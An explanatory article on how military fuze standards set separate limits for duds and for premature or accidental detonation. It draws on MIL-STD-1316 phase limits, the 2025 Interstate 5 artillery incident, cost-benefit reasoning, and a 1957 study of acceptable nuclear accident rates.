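# Functional Reliability and Safety Reliability in Weapon Systems: Why Arming and Detonation Are Held to Different Standards

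## What a fuze does and the two ways it can fail

A fuze keeps a munition safe until someone uses it and then sets off its main charge. Artillery shells, bombs, missiles, torpedoes and mines all have one. A fuze can fail in two ways. The munition may fail to explode at its target, or it may explode in the depot, in the gun or over people who were never the target. Armed forces set separate limits for these failures, and the limit for the second is much stricter. They often accept that one round in twenty or one in a hundred will not go off, but they ask that no more than one in a million arm or explode when it should not.

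*Fuzing*, a naval textbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a guidance system can recover from a passing fault and a radar can give many false alarms and still be useful. A fuze and its warhead, however, act once and irreversibly. They have to stay inert until the target appears and then work within a fraction of a millisecond.

### One shell, from factory to target

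While an artillery shell is being made, transported, stored, perhaps for decades, and loaded, its fuze only has to prevent an explosion. *MIL-STD-1316E*, a US Defense Department standard for safe fuze design, calls the parts that do this the fuze safety system. The system consists of every device in the fuze that prevents arming and functioning until the fuze has sensed a valid launch and a set delay has passed.

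Firing the gun exposes the shell to physical conditions that should never occur in transport or storage. Each safety feature in the fuze blocks arming until it senses one of those conditions. Once every block is removed, the fuze can arm, which means it changes from being unable to set off the main charge to being able to. Arming can happen in stages. Robbins (2008), in *Fuzing Timelines and Operational Sequencing*, a briefing on a NATO industry study of air-dropped weapons, charted three states: unarmed, partially armed and armed.

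*MIL-STD-1316E* counts a fuze that relies on a physical barrier as armed once the barrier would let a detonation through in at least 0.5 percent of cases, or one in 200, at a confidence level of 95 percent. Anyone judging safety must treat a fuze at that threshold as live, but a gunner who depended on it would get 199 duds out of 200. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, quoted the same threshold from the standard's later revision F and asked his audience of fuze engineers whether "armed" has a different definition when the subject is performance. The high dud rate at the safety threshold suggests that performance needs a separate definition.

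A shell that armed in the barrel or just beyond it could kill its own crew, so the fuze delays arming for a certain time or distance after launch. The delay should last at least until the shell reaches the safe separation distance. *MIL-STD-1316E*, as quoted in *Safe-Separation Analysis System Safety Engineering Study* (Hall, Terry and colleagues, 2008), defines this as the minimum distance between launcher and munition beyond which the hazards of an explosion to the launcher and its personnel "are acceptable". Some risk to them may therefore remain, and the definition does not cover people farther along the flight path. The terminology can be confusing. Hall and colleagues found that analysts in every US service called safe-separation analysis "safe escape" analysis, and that a military handbook on aircraft weapons used "safe separation" to mean a bomb's clean departure from the aircraft.

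At the target, a timer or sensor gives the signal and the shell functions. In this field, "functions" means only that the munition goes off, whether or not anyone wanted it to, and not that it works properly, as the word implies in ordinary speech.

### Four outcomes

Whether a munition should function at a given moment and whether it does are separate questions. Crossing them gives four outcomes.

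| | The munition functions | The munition does not function |
|---|---|---|
| **It should function** | Intended explosion (true positive) | Dud (false negative) |
| **It should not function** | Premature (false positive) | Munition stays safe (true negative) |

The terms in brackets come from the statistics of tests and alarms. A smoke detector that stays silent in a fire gives a false negative, and one that goes off because of burnt toast gives a false positive. For a fuze, the "positive" is the explosion. *MIL-STD-1316E* defines a dud as a munition that has failed to function "although functioning was intended". A premature is a munition that functions before or without the intended conditions.

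A shell may spend twenty years in the lower row of the table, where any explosion is an accident, and only a moment in the upper row, when it is meant to explode. A dud lying in a field is back in the lower row because it should no longer explode, but it may now be armed and outside the control of anyone trained to handle it.

Design changes that reduce one error can increase the other. An example from the FAS chapter is a detonator so insensitive that it survives rough handling but fails to fire when the shell hits its target.

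Early arming has no cell of its own in the table. A fuze that arms in the depot has lost the barrier that kept it safe, but nothing has exploded, and something must still trigger it. The probability of a premature that comes about in this way is a product of two terms:

P(premature) = P(early arming) × P(trigger, given early arming)

Suppose that one fuze in a thousand arms early, and that one in a thousand of those then receives a stray trigger. One fuze in a million would then detonate prematurely. But the chance of a stray trigger depends heavily on circumstances. If a shell built to explode on impact arms early and then falls off a truck, that chance may be close to one, and safety depends almost entirely on preventing early arming. This is a good reason to treat early arming as a failure in its own right. The FAS chapter does this by defining a safety failure as occurring as soon as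 a weapon becomes armed other than through its normal firing sequence.

Some accidental explosions bypass these two steps. Enough heat or a nearby blast can set off the main charge directly, whatever state the fuze is in, so even a fuze with a perfect safety record does not make a munition perfectly safe.

### Two reliabilities on one timeline

Kunstmann, in *Shipboard Submunition Fuze Safety and Reliability Improvement*, a US Navy briefing from 2006, gave each kind of success its own number. Functional reliability is the ability to do the desired thing at the desired time. If 99 munitions out of 100 function, it is 99/100, or 0.99. Safety is the ability to prevent undesired hazardous events, and engineers usually state it as a failure rate F, such as one in a million. Kunstmann showed that the same quantity can also take the form of a reliability:

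R = 1 − F = 1 − 0.000001 = 0.999999

A functional reliability of 0.99 and a safety reliability of 0.999999 differ by less than one percentage point, but the failure rates they allow differ by a factor of ten thousand. The first allows 10,000 duds per million munitions fired, and the second allows one unsafe event per million munitions exposed to some hazard. Safety engineers therefore tend to work with the failure rate.

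Neither figure can replace the other. Kunstmann wrote about submunitions, the small munitions that a larger one scatters. Several widely used types met neither the Pentagon's policy on reliability nor the Navy's requirement for safety aboard ship. Designers of nuclear weapons call these two demands "always" and "never".

The two reliabilities also apply largely to different parts of a munition's life. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, presented a timeline of that life for the US board that maintains the country's fuze standards. It runs from manufacture, shipping and storage through pre-launch and safe separation to the final phase at the target, with one stretch labelled "fuze safety" and a later one "fuze reliability". Robbins had drawn a similar chart for air-dropped weapons in 2008, with the boundary at the point where the weapon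 is a safe distance from the crewed aircraft that released it. The risk has to stay below one in a million until that point, after which the concern is whether the weapon detects its target and explodes.

The boundary is less clear in practice than on a chart. Aircraft sometimes return with their bombs, and Robbins included a loop in which ground crews unload the weapon, check it and prepare the fuze for reuse. Ostar-Exel and Picinic likewise extended the fuze's safety requirements to the recovery and disposal of munitions, after the fuze should have worked. Robbins observed that safety requirements at the time focused on the period up to safe separation, while expectations about unexploded munitions were growing.

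### Why "99.9% reliable" means nothing by itself

On 18 October 2025, US Marines fired howitzers over Interstate 5, the main highway between Los Angeles and San Diego, to celebrate the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. One shell exploded too soon, 453 metres up and about one kilometre from its gun, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘One in a million’ malfunction rained shrapnel onto Interstate 5*. Fragments hit a police car and a police motorcycle but injured nobody. The governor of California had closed the highway for the event.

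Investigators described the I-5 explosion as one in a million. Doug Krugman, a retired Marine officer, told reporters that this type of fuze "functions correctly better than 99.9% of the time", according to KPBS's *'One in a million' defect led to October I-5 artillery explosion* (2026). Both statements can be true because they may count different failures. A fuze functions correctly only if it neither detonates early nor fails to detonate, so most of the remaining failures could be duds, shells that landed and did not explode. The phrase "155mm fuze malfunction" in the title of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation* (2026) could also describe a dud.

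The difference is large for anyone under the flight path. Weber (2026), in *‘One in a million’ shrapnel rain fell on California highway*, reported that the Marines had planned to fire 60 rounds in five minutes but stopped after the early burst in the first volley. If one round in a thousand exploded early, the chance of at least one early explosion in 60 rounds would be about 6 percent. At one in a million, it would be about 1 in 17,000. If the one round in a thousand that failed were instead a dud, it would not endanger the highway, but whoever cleared the impact area would have to deal with it. Anyone quoting a reliability figure therefore has to specify which kind of failure it measures.

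A failure rate also needs a stated denominator, the total out of which failures are counted. The "one in a million" figure at Camp Pendleton, the base where the Marines were firing, was a manufacturing tolerance of one defective fuze per million made, not an estimate of early explosions per million shots. A defect might produce a dud instead, and a fuze without defects might go off early for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. The investigators thought that the guns might have been too close together, or that stray electromagnetic energy might have disturbed the fuze, but they could not test this and reached no definitive answer. If either suspicion is right, the manufacturing tolerance can't be used to estimate the risk of an early explosion that day.

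The fuze's service record can't settle the matter either without the total number of firings. It included one earlier malfunction, at Fort Drum in 2017, when a shell exploded after hitting something in flight, according to Task & Purpose's *‘One-in-a-million’ malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode over highway*. Two early explosions would be a rate of one in a million if there had been two million firings, but two hundred times that if there had been ten thousand. The investigators wrote only that Marines had used the same combination of shell, fuze and gun "thousands of times."

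The same number of withdrawn shells can look alarming or trivial depending on the total it is compared with. In November 2024 Ukraine investigated domestically made 120 mm mortar shells after soldiers posted videos of rounds that did not explode or missed their targets, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry investigating faulty mortar shells*. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine withdraws over 20,000 mortar shells due to malfunction* (2024) reports that a minister then announced the withdrawal of about 24,000 of 54,000 suspect shells. That is 44 percent of the suspect shells, but the minister also put it at less than 1 percent of the year's defence production. Both percentages count shells withdrawn, whereas a dud rate is the share of fired shells that failed. A shell that misses its target may also have a working fuze.

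Specialists also have trouble comparing risks measured in different units. When Hall and colleagues looked for a standard for judging the danger that an aircraft's own weapons pose to it, they found accident rates per flight hour, combat hits per sortie and fragment hits per weapon released. They headed the comparison "Apples and Oranges". A sortie can last several hours and include several releases, so the same figure represents a different risk on each scale.

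The meaning of "one in a million" also depends on the phase it covers. It might apply to a shell's entire time in storage or to each year of it, and the yearly risk would add up to about one in 50,000 over twenty years. Neither figure covers the seconds after firing, when the shell is under stresses that don't occur in storage.

A usable pair of requirements might therefore be that no more than one in a hundred shells fired at a target fails to function, and that no more than one in a million fuzes arms or functions during storage, transport and handling up to launch. Even with the event, phase and denominator stated, the two figures are far apart. The FAS chapter gives typical functional reliabilities from 0.95 for complex missile fuzes to 0.999 for the contact fuzes of shells and bombs, but the same safety figure of one in a million for all of them. The people who write and check these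 requirements have to explain why the safety requirement is so much stricter and establish whether anyone can show that a fuze meets it.

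## Writing the two requirements: which event, in which phase, at what limit

The United States sets its safety limits for fuzes in paragraph 4.3 of MIL-STD-1316. The limits apply from the fuze's manufacture until safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". The paragraph has no figure for how often a munition must explode at its target, so anyone writing requirements for a new munition can take the safety limits from the standard but has to find the functional limit elsewhere.

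### The limits in paragraph 4.3

*MIL-STD-1316E*, the 1998 revision, divides the time before safe separation into three phases and sets a maximum safety system failure rate for each. This rate is the fraction of fuzes that fail to prevent arming or functioning.

| Phase | Limit for arming | Limit for functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Until someone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000, counted together with functioning | 1 in 1,000,000, counted together with arming |
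| From then until the munition leaves the tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Manufacture, transport, storage and loading all fall in the first row. The limit there covers arming or functioning "irrespective of arming", so it includes a fuze that explodes without having armed. Both events count toward the same limit, so if one fuze in a million armed and a different one exploded without arming, that would be two failures and the design would miss the limit.

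DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US Army briefing, lists the same limits slightly differently. It sets separate limits for arming before launch and functioning before launch, each at one in a million. Taken literally, this would allow up to two unsafe fuzes in a million. "Before launch" may also end later than "before the arming sequence starts", because a missile can begin arming while it is still on its launcher. Neither difference matters much for a shell, but a contract should state which version it uses.

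Once the gun fires, the arming limit becomes a hundred times looser, but the functioning limit stays at one in a million until the shell leaves the barrel, because an explosion inside the barrel could kill the crew. A bomb has no barrel, so its arming limit goes straight from one in a million to one in a thousand when the arming sequence starts.

The standard sets no numerical limit on functioning after the munition leaves the muzzle or aircraft and before it reaches safe separation. The rate must be as low as practical and consistent with the accepted risk of that munition exploding prematurely. The people responsible for each bomb or shell therefore have to set the figure themselves.

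None of these limits applies after safe separation, unless friendly forces still need protection. The shell that burst near Interstate 5 was about a kilometre from its gun, probably well past safe separation, and the motorists below were not "friendly forces" in any ordinary sense. DEVCOM Armaments Center called the danger to people under a flight path "overhead safety" and assigned it to a review board that also deals with reliability and unexploded ordnance, separate from the boards that examine fuzes.

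### Why the arming limit loosens

Paragraph 4.3 doesn't explain why its limits change from phase to phase. The US Department of Defense (2004) later issued a handbook, MIL-HDBK-504, to preserve the historical rationale for some of the standard's requirements, so that engineers could judge when new technology justified departing from them. Still, the main reasons for the looser arming limits are fairly easy to reconstruct.

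The longer a fuze is armed before it should be, the more likely it is to meet a stray trigger. Suppose such triggers occur at random, once in ten years on average. A fuze that armed at the start of twenty years in a depot would have an 86 percent chance of meeting at least one, while a fuze that armed one second early would have a chance of about one in 300 million. This calculation understates the risk in the gun, because firing subjects a shell to far more violent forces than storage does, and those forces might themselves act as the trigger. That is a good reason to keep the strict limit on functioning in the barrel even while relaxing the limit on arming.

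The fuze also has to arm soon after launch to be useful, and arming distance varies from fuze to fuze. Suppose safe separation is 100 metres and arming distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. To limit early arming to one fuze in a thousand, the designer has to set the average arming distance at about 131 metres. A limit of one in a million would raise the average to about 148 metres, and more shells would then fail against nearby targets. Real fuzes may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, but a stricter limit on early arming still requires later arming or a more precise fuze.

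An armed fuze still needs a firing stimulus, and the two in-barrel limits show how much a designer can rely on this.

### What the two barrel limits imply together

If early arming is the only way in which a fuze can go off in the barrel, the earlier formula for prematures links the two limits. The chance of functioning equals the chance of arming times the chance that an armed fuze then goes off:

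0.000001 = 0.0001 × 0.01

So if one fuze in 10,000 arms in the barrel, no more than one in 100 of those may go off there. Out of 100 million shells fired, 10,000 could arm in the barrel and 100 could explode there.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is not a separate requirement. If only one fuze in a million armed in the barrel, the design would meet both limits even if every one of those fuzes exploded. But if fuzes arm in the barrel at the maximum allowed rate, the designer needs evidence that at least 99 percent of those early-armed fuzes will not explode before leaving the gun.

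That evidence may be hard to get when one event can both arm a fuze and set it off. If the jolt that arms a faulty fuze also sets it off, the probability that an armed fuze goes off is close to one, and the arming rate has to come down to about one in a million. Explosions that bypass arming also count against the allowance. If they account for half of it, only one early-armed fuze in 200 can be allowed to go off.

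Paragraph 4.3 allows a range of explosion rates during the flight to safe separation. If early arming occurs at its limit of one in a thousand, and one early-armed fuze in a hundred goes off, one munition in 100,000 would explode too close to its user. To reduce that rate to one in a million, only one early-armed fuze in a thousand could go off. The standard permits either rate, as long as it is as low as practical and the responsible authority has accepted the risk.

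### What counts as armed

All of the arming limits depend on when a fuze counts as armed. For a fuze with a physical barrier, the threshold is 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Under the revision F definition, which Lalbahadur reproduced, a fuze without a barrier is armed when the available firing stimulus reaches the fuze's "maximum no-fire stimulus", roughly the strongest stimulus that its first explosive element can receive and still be relied on not to fire.

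Both tests have the same wording in *MIL-STD-1316E*, but the threshold for fuzes without a barrier may have moved, because revision F redefined the maximum no-fire stimulus. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, a US Navy design guide, treated such a fuze as armed once it had enough energy for a one in a million chance of setting off the first element. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, a briefing by the head of the Army's fuze office, described plans for a threshold of one in 200. A fuze with a one in 10,000 chance of responding would be armed under Fowler's definition but unarmed under the one Janow described. Two programmes using different definitions could therefore report very different rates of early arming for identical fuzes.

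The confidence level causes another difficulty. Suppose that engineers test a barrier in one position 20 times and one detonation gets through. Their best estimate of the rate is 5 percent, ten times the 0.5 percent threshold. But with so few trials, they can only be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above about 0.26 percent. If a fuze counts as armed only when tests have proved that the rate meets the threshold, a fuze with its barrier in this position still counts as unarmed, which would be an absurd result for a safety standard.

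On the cautious reading, a fuze counts as unarmed only when tests have ruled out a rate of 0.5 percent, which would take 598 trials without a detonation getting through. Janow's planned definition for electrical and similar stimuli explicitly took the same cautious approach. It used the lower confidence limit, so uncertainty about the threshold made the permitted stimulus smaller.

Someone assessing performance instead needs to know whether the fuze has armed far enough to work. If the functional requirement is 0.995, the barrier must let the detonation through at least 99.5 percent of the time, and more often if anything else in the fuze can fail.

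Safety and performance assessors also need different distances from a firing test. *JOTP-011* (2014), a joint US test procedure, uses firings to find the "minimum arm distance" and checks that it exceeds the safe separation distance. A performance assessor needs the distance by which nearly every fuze has armed. In the bell-curve example with an average of 131 metres, one fuze in a thousand has armed by 100 metres, and 99.5 percent have armed by about 157 metres. Stating that this fuze "arms at 131 metres" would help neither assessor, since half of the fuzes arm earlier and half later.

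### Where the functional requirement comes from

Fowler noted that MIL-STD-1316 "does not address reliability issues". The required functional reliability comes from the munition's own specification or from a government policy that covers a whole class of munitions. In his chart of NATO's fuze requirements, Robbins similarly distinguished "required" safety levels from "specified" reliability.

Fowler gave a functional reliability of up to 0.995 at 90 percent confidence, or five failures in a thousand, for the device that keeps a fuze safe and then arms it. The FAS chapter's typical values of 0.95 to 0.999 are for entire fuzes. The number can also come from policy, as when the Pentagon set a goal of no more than 1 percent unexploded submunitions.

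These numbers don't all describe the same object. Suppose that an arming device works 99.5 percent of the time and everything else in the munition works 98 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the munition works about 97.5 percent of the time, and about 25 rounds in a thousand are duds, rather than the five that the arming device alone would cause. Because other parts can also fail, specifying a 99 percent reliable fuze doesn't ensure that 99 percent of shells will explode.

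The gap between functional and safety limits also depends on the phase. Fowler wrote that the acceptable probability of a safety failure is normally 100 to 1,000 times smaller than that of a reliability failure. His own figures, a dud rate of five in a thousand and a safety limit of one in a million, differ by a factor of 5,000. The same dud rate is 50 times the paragraph 4.3 limit for arming in the barrel, and only five times the limit for arming between the muzzle and safe separation. The familiar contrast between one in a hundred and one in a million holds for storage and handling, and for explosions in the barrel, but not for early arming in flight.

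Engineers use separate analyses for the two requirements. DEVCOM Armaments Center lists a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of basic faults, for calculating the probability of unintended function, and a reliability analysis for calculating the probability of intended function. The fault tree is "not concerned with functioning as intended", so a fuze that never worked could still have a very low calculated probability of unintended function.

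### Rocket motors, hand-placed charges and NATO

*MIL-STD-1316E* excludes nuclear weapons, hand grenades, hand-held flares and signals, pyrotechnic countermeasures, and munitions placed by hand.

*MIL-STD-1911A*, the standard for those hand-placed munitions, requires a safety failure rate of less than one in a million until someone intentionally begins arming. The user is standing next to the charge at that moment, so safety afterwards depends on how much time the user has to get away.

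*MIL-STD-1901A* covers the systems that ignite rocket motors, because a motor that ignites by accident can do great damage even if the warhead never explodes. It again limits failures to one in a million before intentional arming, but it sets no series of looser limits for later phases. A motor has to ignite while the missile is still at the launcher, so arming cannot wait until the missile is a safe distance away, as it can for a warhead. The standard instead requires the ignition system to delay arming for as long as operations allow, and it forbids any single-point failure before or at the start of arming.

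NATO's standardization agreement STANAG 4187, the counterpart to MIL-STD-1316, was the source of the limit of one in a million that Robbins charted for air-dropped weapons up to safe separation. Robbins gave it as a general "safety/hazard level" and did not split it into arming and functioning, so it may be compatible with the American limit of one in a thousand for arming between release and safe separation. A bomb design that reached the American limit for early arming could still meet the NATO limit if no more than one in a thousand of the bombs that armed early went off. The NATO chart may therefore give the limit on functioning that the American paragraph does not specify.

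### Which text is in force

Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed the standing of these documents in August 2026. The US standards are old, and all three are under revision.

| Document | Subject | Latest version | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-1316F | Fuzes | August 2017 | Revision G started |
| MIL-STD-1901A | Ignition of rocket and missile motors | June 2002 | Revision B in process |
| MIL-STD-1911A | Munitions placed by hand | July 1998 | Revision B started |
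| STANAG 4187 | Fuzes, NATO | June 2022 | None listed |

Janow explained in 2012 that fuze designers had to comply with both revision E of the U.S. fuze standard and the fourth edition of NATO's STANAG 4187 to meet all requirements. Revision F was going to combine the two, and the fifth edition of STANAG 4187 was eventually going to replace revision F. Work has since started on a revision G, so the United States is keeping its own standard, at least for now.

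Revision F, formally titled the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), replaced revision E, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that it was still valid. This section quotes paragraph 4.3 from revision E, which is still easy to find online. The limits appear unchanged, since DEVCOM Armaments Center's 2024 briefing gives the same values and lists revision F as a reference. But revision F's foreword notes that changes to paragraph 4.3 introduced "additional evaluation", so a fuze that met every limit in revision E could still lack an evaluation that revision F requires. A contract should therefore cite revision F and use its wording.

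### A checklist for reading a requirement

The meaning of a safety or reliability figure depends on the event, the phase, the denominator, the confidence level and the environment. Experts have differed even on which event to count. Corbin (1967), in *The Navy's Plans for Design Safety of Fuzes*, defined "unsafety" as the probability of experiencing the destructive forces of one's own weapon before intended launch and safe separation. By that definition, a fuze that armed in a depot but never detonated would not count. Three decades later, Fowler counted any inadvertent arming as a safety failure, whether or not an explosion followed.

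A small change in the denominator can matter just as much. The limit in paragraph 4.3 is expressed in failures per million fuzes, but Fowler restated it as one failure in a million "opportunities". If each handling counts as an opportunity, a fuze handled 50 times could have a lifetime risk of one in 20,000.

Functional and safety requirements differ most in the environments they cover. Corbin pointed out that reliability applies under stated conditions, whereas safety has to hold under any conditions before launch and safe separation. He compared storage and transport to an athlete's journey to a race. Reliability only requires that the athlete arrive fit to run, but safety is concerned with accidents on the way, so designers need to know what kinds to expect. Corbin admitted that nobody had drawn a line between "credible" and "incredible" accidents. *MIL-STD-1316E* defines a credible environment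 as one that the device may be exposed to during its life, including reasonably expected combinations of conditions, so deciding what to include still takes judgement.

The table applies the checklist to paragraph 4.3's limit for storage and handling and to Fowler's functional figure of 0.995. A munition's specification would have to supply the entries missing from the right-hand column.

| What to check | Safety limit before arming begins | Fowler's functional figure |
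|---|---|---|
| Event: what counts as a failure? | Arming or functioning | Failure to work, not defined further |
| Phase: when does the count start and stop? | From manufacture to the intentional start of arming | Not stated |
| Denominator: failures out of how many of what? | One million fuzes | Not stated |
| Confidence: how sure must the evidence make us? | No level given; calculation, checked by test and analysis as far as practical | 90 percent |
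| Environment: under what conditions? | Normal and abnormal, including accidents | Not stated |

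## Choosing the numbers: why safety limits are so much stricter

Fowler gave two reasons why fuze designers are cautious. Safety failures can have extremely severe consequences, and engineers have trouble establishing the failure rate with enough confidence for everything that could happen to a weapon between factory and target. The second reason doesn't explain why the limit is so strict, since, as Fowler pointed out, the rate is hard to measure because the acceptable rate is so small. This difficulty is a good reason to design well inside the limit, but the limit needs another justification.

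### What a dud costs and what an accident costs

An accidental explosion is usually much worse than a dud. A dud wastes a round and leaves the target standing, while an accidental explosion can kill the gun's crew or, in a depot, set off the munitions stored nearby. But a shell that goes off alone on an empty range does little more harm than a dud, and an anti-missile missile that fails to explode could let an attack destroy a ship and kill everyone aboard. The FAS chapter still gives the same safety limit, one in a million, for missiles and shells. That limit would vary a great deal from weapon to weapon if it depended only on the harm done by each kind of failure.

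Gunners can often make up for a dud by firing again. If 5 percent of shells fail, and they fail independently, two shells in a row will both fail only once in 400 times. A battery that needs 100 explosions has to fire about 105 shells on average, which takes only a little more time. Extra shells can't undo an explosion in the depot. Firing again also makes up for a dud only if there is time for another shot and the next shell doesn't share the first one's defect. It works well in a long bombardment, but poorly with a bad batch of fuzes or a missile that gets one chance at its target.

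Duds and accidental detonations also tend to harm different people. An army that accepts a 5 percent dud rate has to fire the extra shells itself, but the drivers on Interstate 5 had no say in the choice of fuze, and neither do people who live beside a depot. This is a strong argument for strict safety limits wherever the public is exposed. It can also justify a stricter limit on duds, because infantry waiting for artillery support can die when a shell fails to explode, and so can a farmer who finds it later.

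Crews also have to be willing to handle the weapon. Loaders who expect a shell to go off during loading may work slowly or refuse to work, and the army then loses some of the firepower it bought. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, which engineered much of the US nuclear arsenal, says that safety need not reduce what a weapon can do and that the military might be able to keep a safer weapon closer to readiness.

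Trust can't fully explain a limit as strict as one in a million, however. If a loader handles 10,000 shells in a career, and each has a one in a million chance of exploding in the loader's hands, the chance of an accident is 1 percent. At one in 100,000 it would be about 10 percent. Most loaders would never see an accident in either case, so they would learn little from experience about which fuze they had. Duds are common enough for crews to notice, and the Ukrainian soldiers who posted videos of faulty mortar shells in 2024 had good reason to distrust them.

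### How strong the evidence for firing has to be

Decision theory has a rule for weighing a shell's long storage against the one instant in which it should explode, and a designer can use it to choose the signals that should set off a fuze. The fuze should fire only if

P(signal | firing is right) / P(signal | firing is wrong) > (cost of a premature / cost of a dud) × (P(firing is wrong) / P(firing is right))

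The left-hand side is the evidence ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is when the munition should explode than when it should not. The first term on the right is the cost ratio. The second is the prior odds against a proper firing, before anyone takes the signal into account.

The rule comes from comparing the expected losses of firing and holding back. The expected loss of firing is the loss from a premature times the probability, given the signal, that firing is wrong. The expected loss of holding back is the loss from a dud times the probability, given the signal, that firing is right. Firing is better when its expected loss is smaller. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of firing after the signal are the prior odds times the evidence ratio. Substituting these odds into the comparison and rearranging gives the rule.

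Suppose a shell spends twenty years in storage, there is one second in which it should explode, and a premature explosion is 1,000 times as bad as a dud. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so the prior odds against firing in any given second are about 630 million to one. To justify firing, the evidence ratio then has to exceed 630 billion.

It would be hard to find a single signal that good. If two signals are independent and each is a million times more likely at the right moment, together they give a ratio of a trillion, which is enough. But if a truck crash could produce both, the second signal might add almost nothing.

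Once the fuze has sensed a genuine launch, the right second to detonate may fall within the next minute, so the prior odds against any given second drop to about 60 to one. If a premature detonation is still counted as 1,000 times worse than a dud, the signal at the target needs an evidence ratio of only 60,000. If the shell is also past everyone its users want to protect, a premature detonation may be no worse for them than a dud, and a ratio of 60 would be enough. This is why some safety limits loosen after launch.

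The limit of one in a million in MIL-STD-1316 covers the whole period from manufacture to the start of arming. Spread over twenty years, it allows one failure in 175 billion hours. Storage time therefore explains why the permitted hourly rate is so low, but not why the limit for the entire period is thousands of times stricter than the limit on duds.

Unfired shells account for a small part of the gap. If an army fires only one shell in ten, it bears the storage risk of ten shells for each one it fires. That would justify making the safety limit perhaps ten times stricter.

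### 100,000 shells

Suppose that an army buys 100,000 shells and eventually fires them all. A safety limit of one in a million allows 0.1 expected accidents before arming begins, or about one accident for every ten such purchases. A functional reliability of 95 percent allows 5,000 duds. If the army wanted both kinds of failure to cause the same expected loss, then

0.1 × cost of an accident = 5,000 × cost of a dud

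and one accident would count as 50,000 duds. The real figure would have to be higher still for an explosion, because the safety limit also counts fuzes that arm early and never go off.

A sensible limit depends on what each further reduction in the failure rate costs, as well as on how much the army values avoiding the failure, so 50,000 should not be read as the value it places on avoiding an accident. An army should keep reducing a failure rate until the next improvement would cost more than it saves, and this point can come much sooner for one kind of failure than for the other.

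Suppose an accident is really as bad as 2,000 duds. Suppose also that, for the whole purchase, making accidents ten times rarer costs as much as 460 duds, while making duds ten times rarer costs as much as 11,500. The table shows what happens if the army changes either limit, with all amounts in duds.

| Change | Effect on the cost of the shells | Effect on expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 460 more | 180 less |
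| Accidents, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 460 less | 1,800 more |
| Duds, from 5 percent to 0.5 percent | 11,500 more | 4,500 less |
| Duds, from 5 percent to 50 percent | 11,500 less | 45,000 more |

Every change leaves the army worse off, so it should keep both limits where they are. In this example an accident is as bad as 2,000 duds, but the simple calculation gives 50,000. That figure is 25 times too high because making duds ten times rarer costs 25 times as much as making accidents ten times rarer. If preventing accidents cost more than preventing duds, the same limits would imply that an accident was worse than 50,000 duds.

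The low cost of safety may therefore explain as much of the gap as the harm from accidents does. I-5-style accidents and depot explosions are terrible, but a limit of one in a million would still make little sense if it doubled the price of every shell. Because the limit applies to each fuze, the expected number of failures grows with the number of fuzes. At one in a million, an army with ten million fuzes would expect ten failures, while the buyer of 100,000 would expect 0.1.

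### The 1957 study: a limit taken from natural disasters

Another way to choose a limit is to start with the number of accidents a country could tolerate and divide it among its weapons. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) took this approach. The Project was a joint agency that handled nuclear weapons for the US armed services. In the title, "premature" refers to an unintended nuclear explosion.

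The Project had reviewed the safety requirements for new nuclear weapons from January 1956 to March 1957 and found unexplained differences between them. The limit for storage was one in a million for one warhead and one in 100,000 for a proposed family of weapons. The requirements also tended to leave out human error, which the Project thought made the weapons look safer than they were.

It found only one earlier study that offered a logical basis for a limit, a 1955 report by the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development. The Army's analysts assigned each major US catastrophe of the previous fifty years an equivalent nuclear yield, based on the number of people killed, the property damage, or both. They then plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. They reasoned that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

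The wartime rates they proposed were roughly the actual disaster rates, and the peacetime rates were about a tenth as high. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* gives a clean copy of the peacetime rates and recalculates the chance of getting through ten years without an accident. Yields are in kilotons and megatons, the explosive power of a thousand and a million tons of TNT respectively.

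| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidents per year | Average interval | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | Over 99% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years | Over 99% |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.0003 | 3,300 years | Over 99% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years | 98% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years | 92% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years | 61% |

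The rates apply to all US weapons of a given size together. To get a limit for a single weapon, the Project multiplied the yearly rate by the weapon's life in years and divided by the number of such weapons:

P = A × L / N

Here P is the acceptable probability of a premature over one weapon's life, A is the acceptable number of accidents per year, L is the weapon's life and N is the number of weapons. The Project assumed a life of ten years and a hypothetical stockpile for 1960 to 1965. For 1,000 weapons of 1 to 10 megatons, for example, the acceptable lifetime probability for each weapon would be 0.00005 × 10 / 1,000, or one in two million.

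The Project tightened the resulting limit for the smallest weapons because it judged their chance of ten accident-free years too low, and it rounded the other limits to a few simple figures. Its design goal was a chance of less than one in 10 million that a given weapon would detonate prematurely, from any cause, at any point in its life, including its use. If that goal would make a weapon "militarily unusable", designers could use separate limits for each phase instead.

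| Phase | Limit from all causes, per weapon per stockpile life |
|---|---|
| Storage, transport and maintenance | 1 in 10,000,000 above 1 kiloton; 1 in 100,000 below |
| Ready for use, until the drop sequence or launch | 1 in 50,000 above 10 kilotons; 1 in 10,000 below |
| Missile in flight over friendly troops or populations | 1 in 50,000 above 10 kilotons; 1 in 10,000 below |
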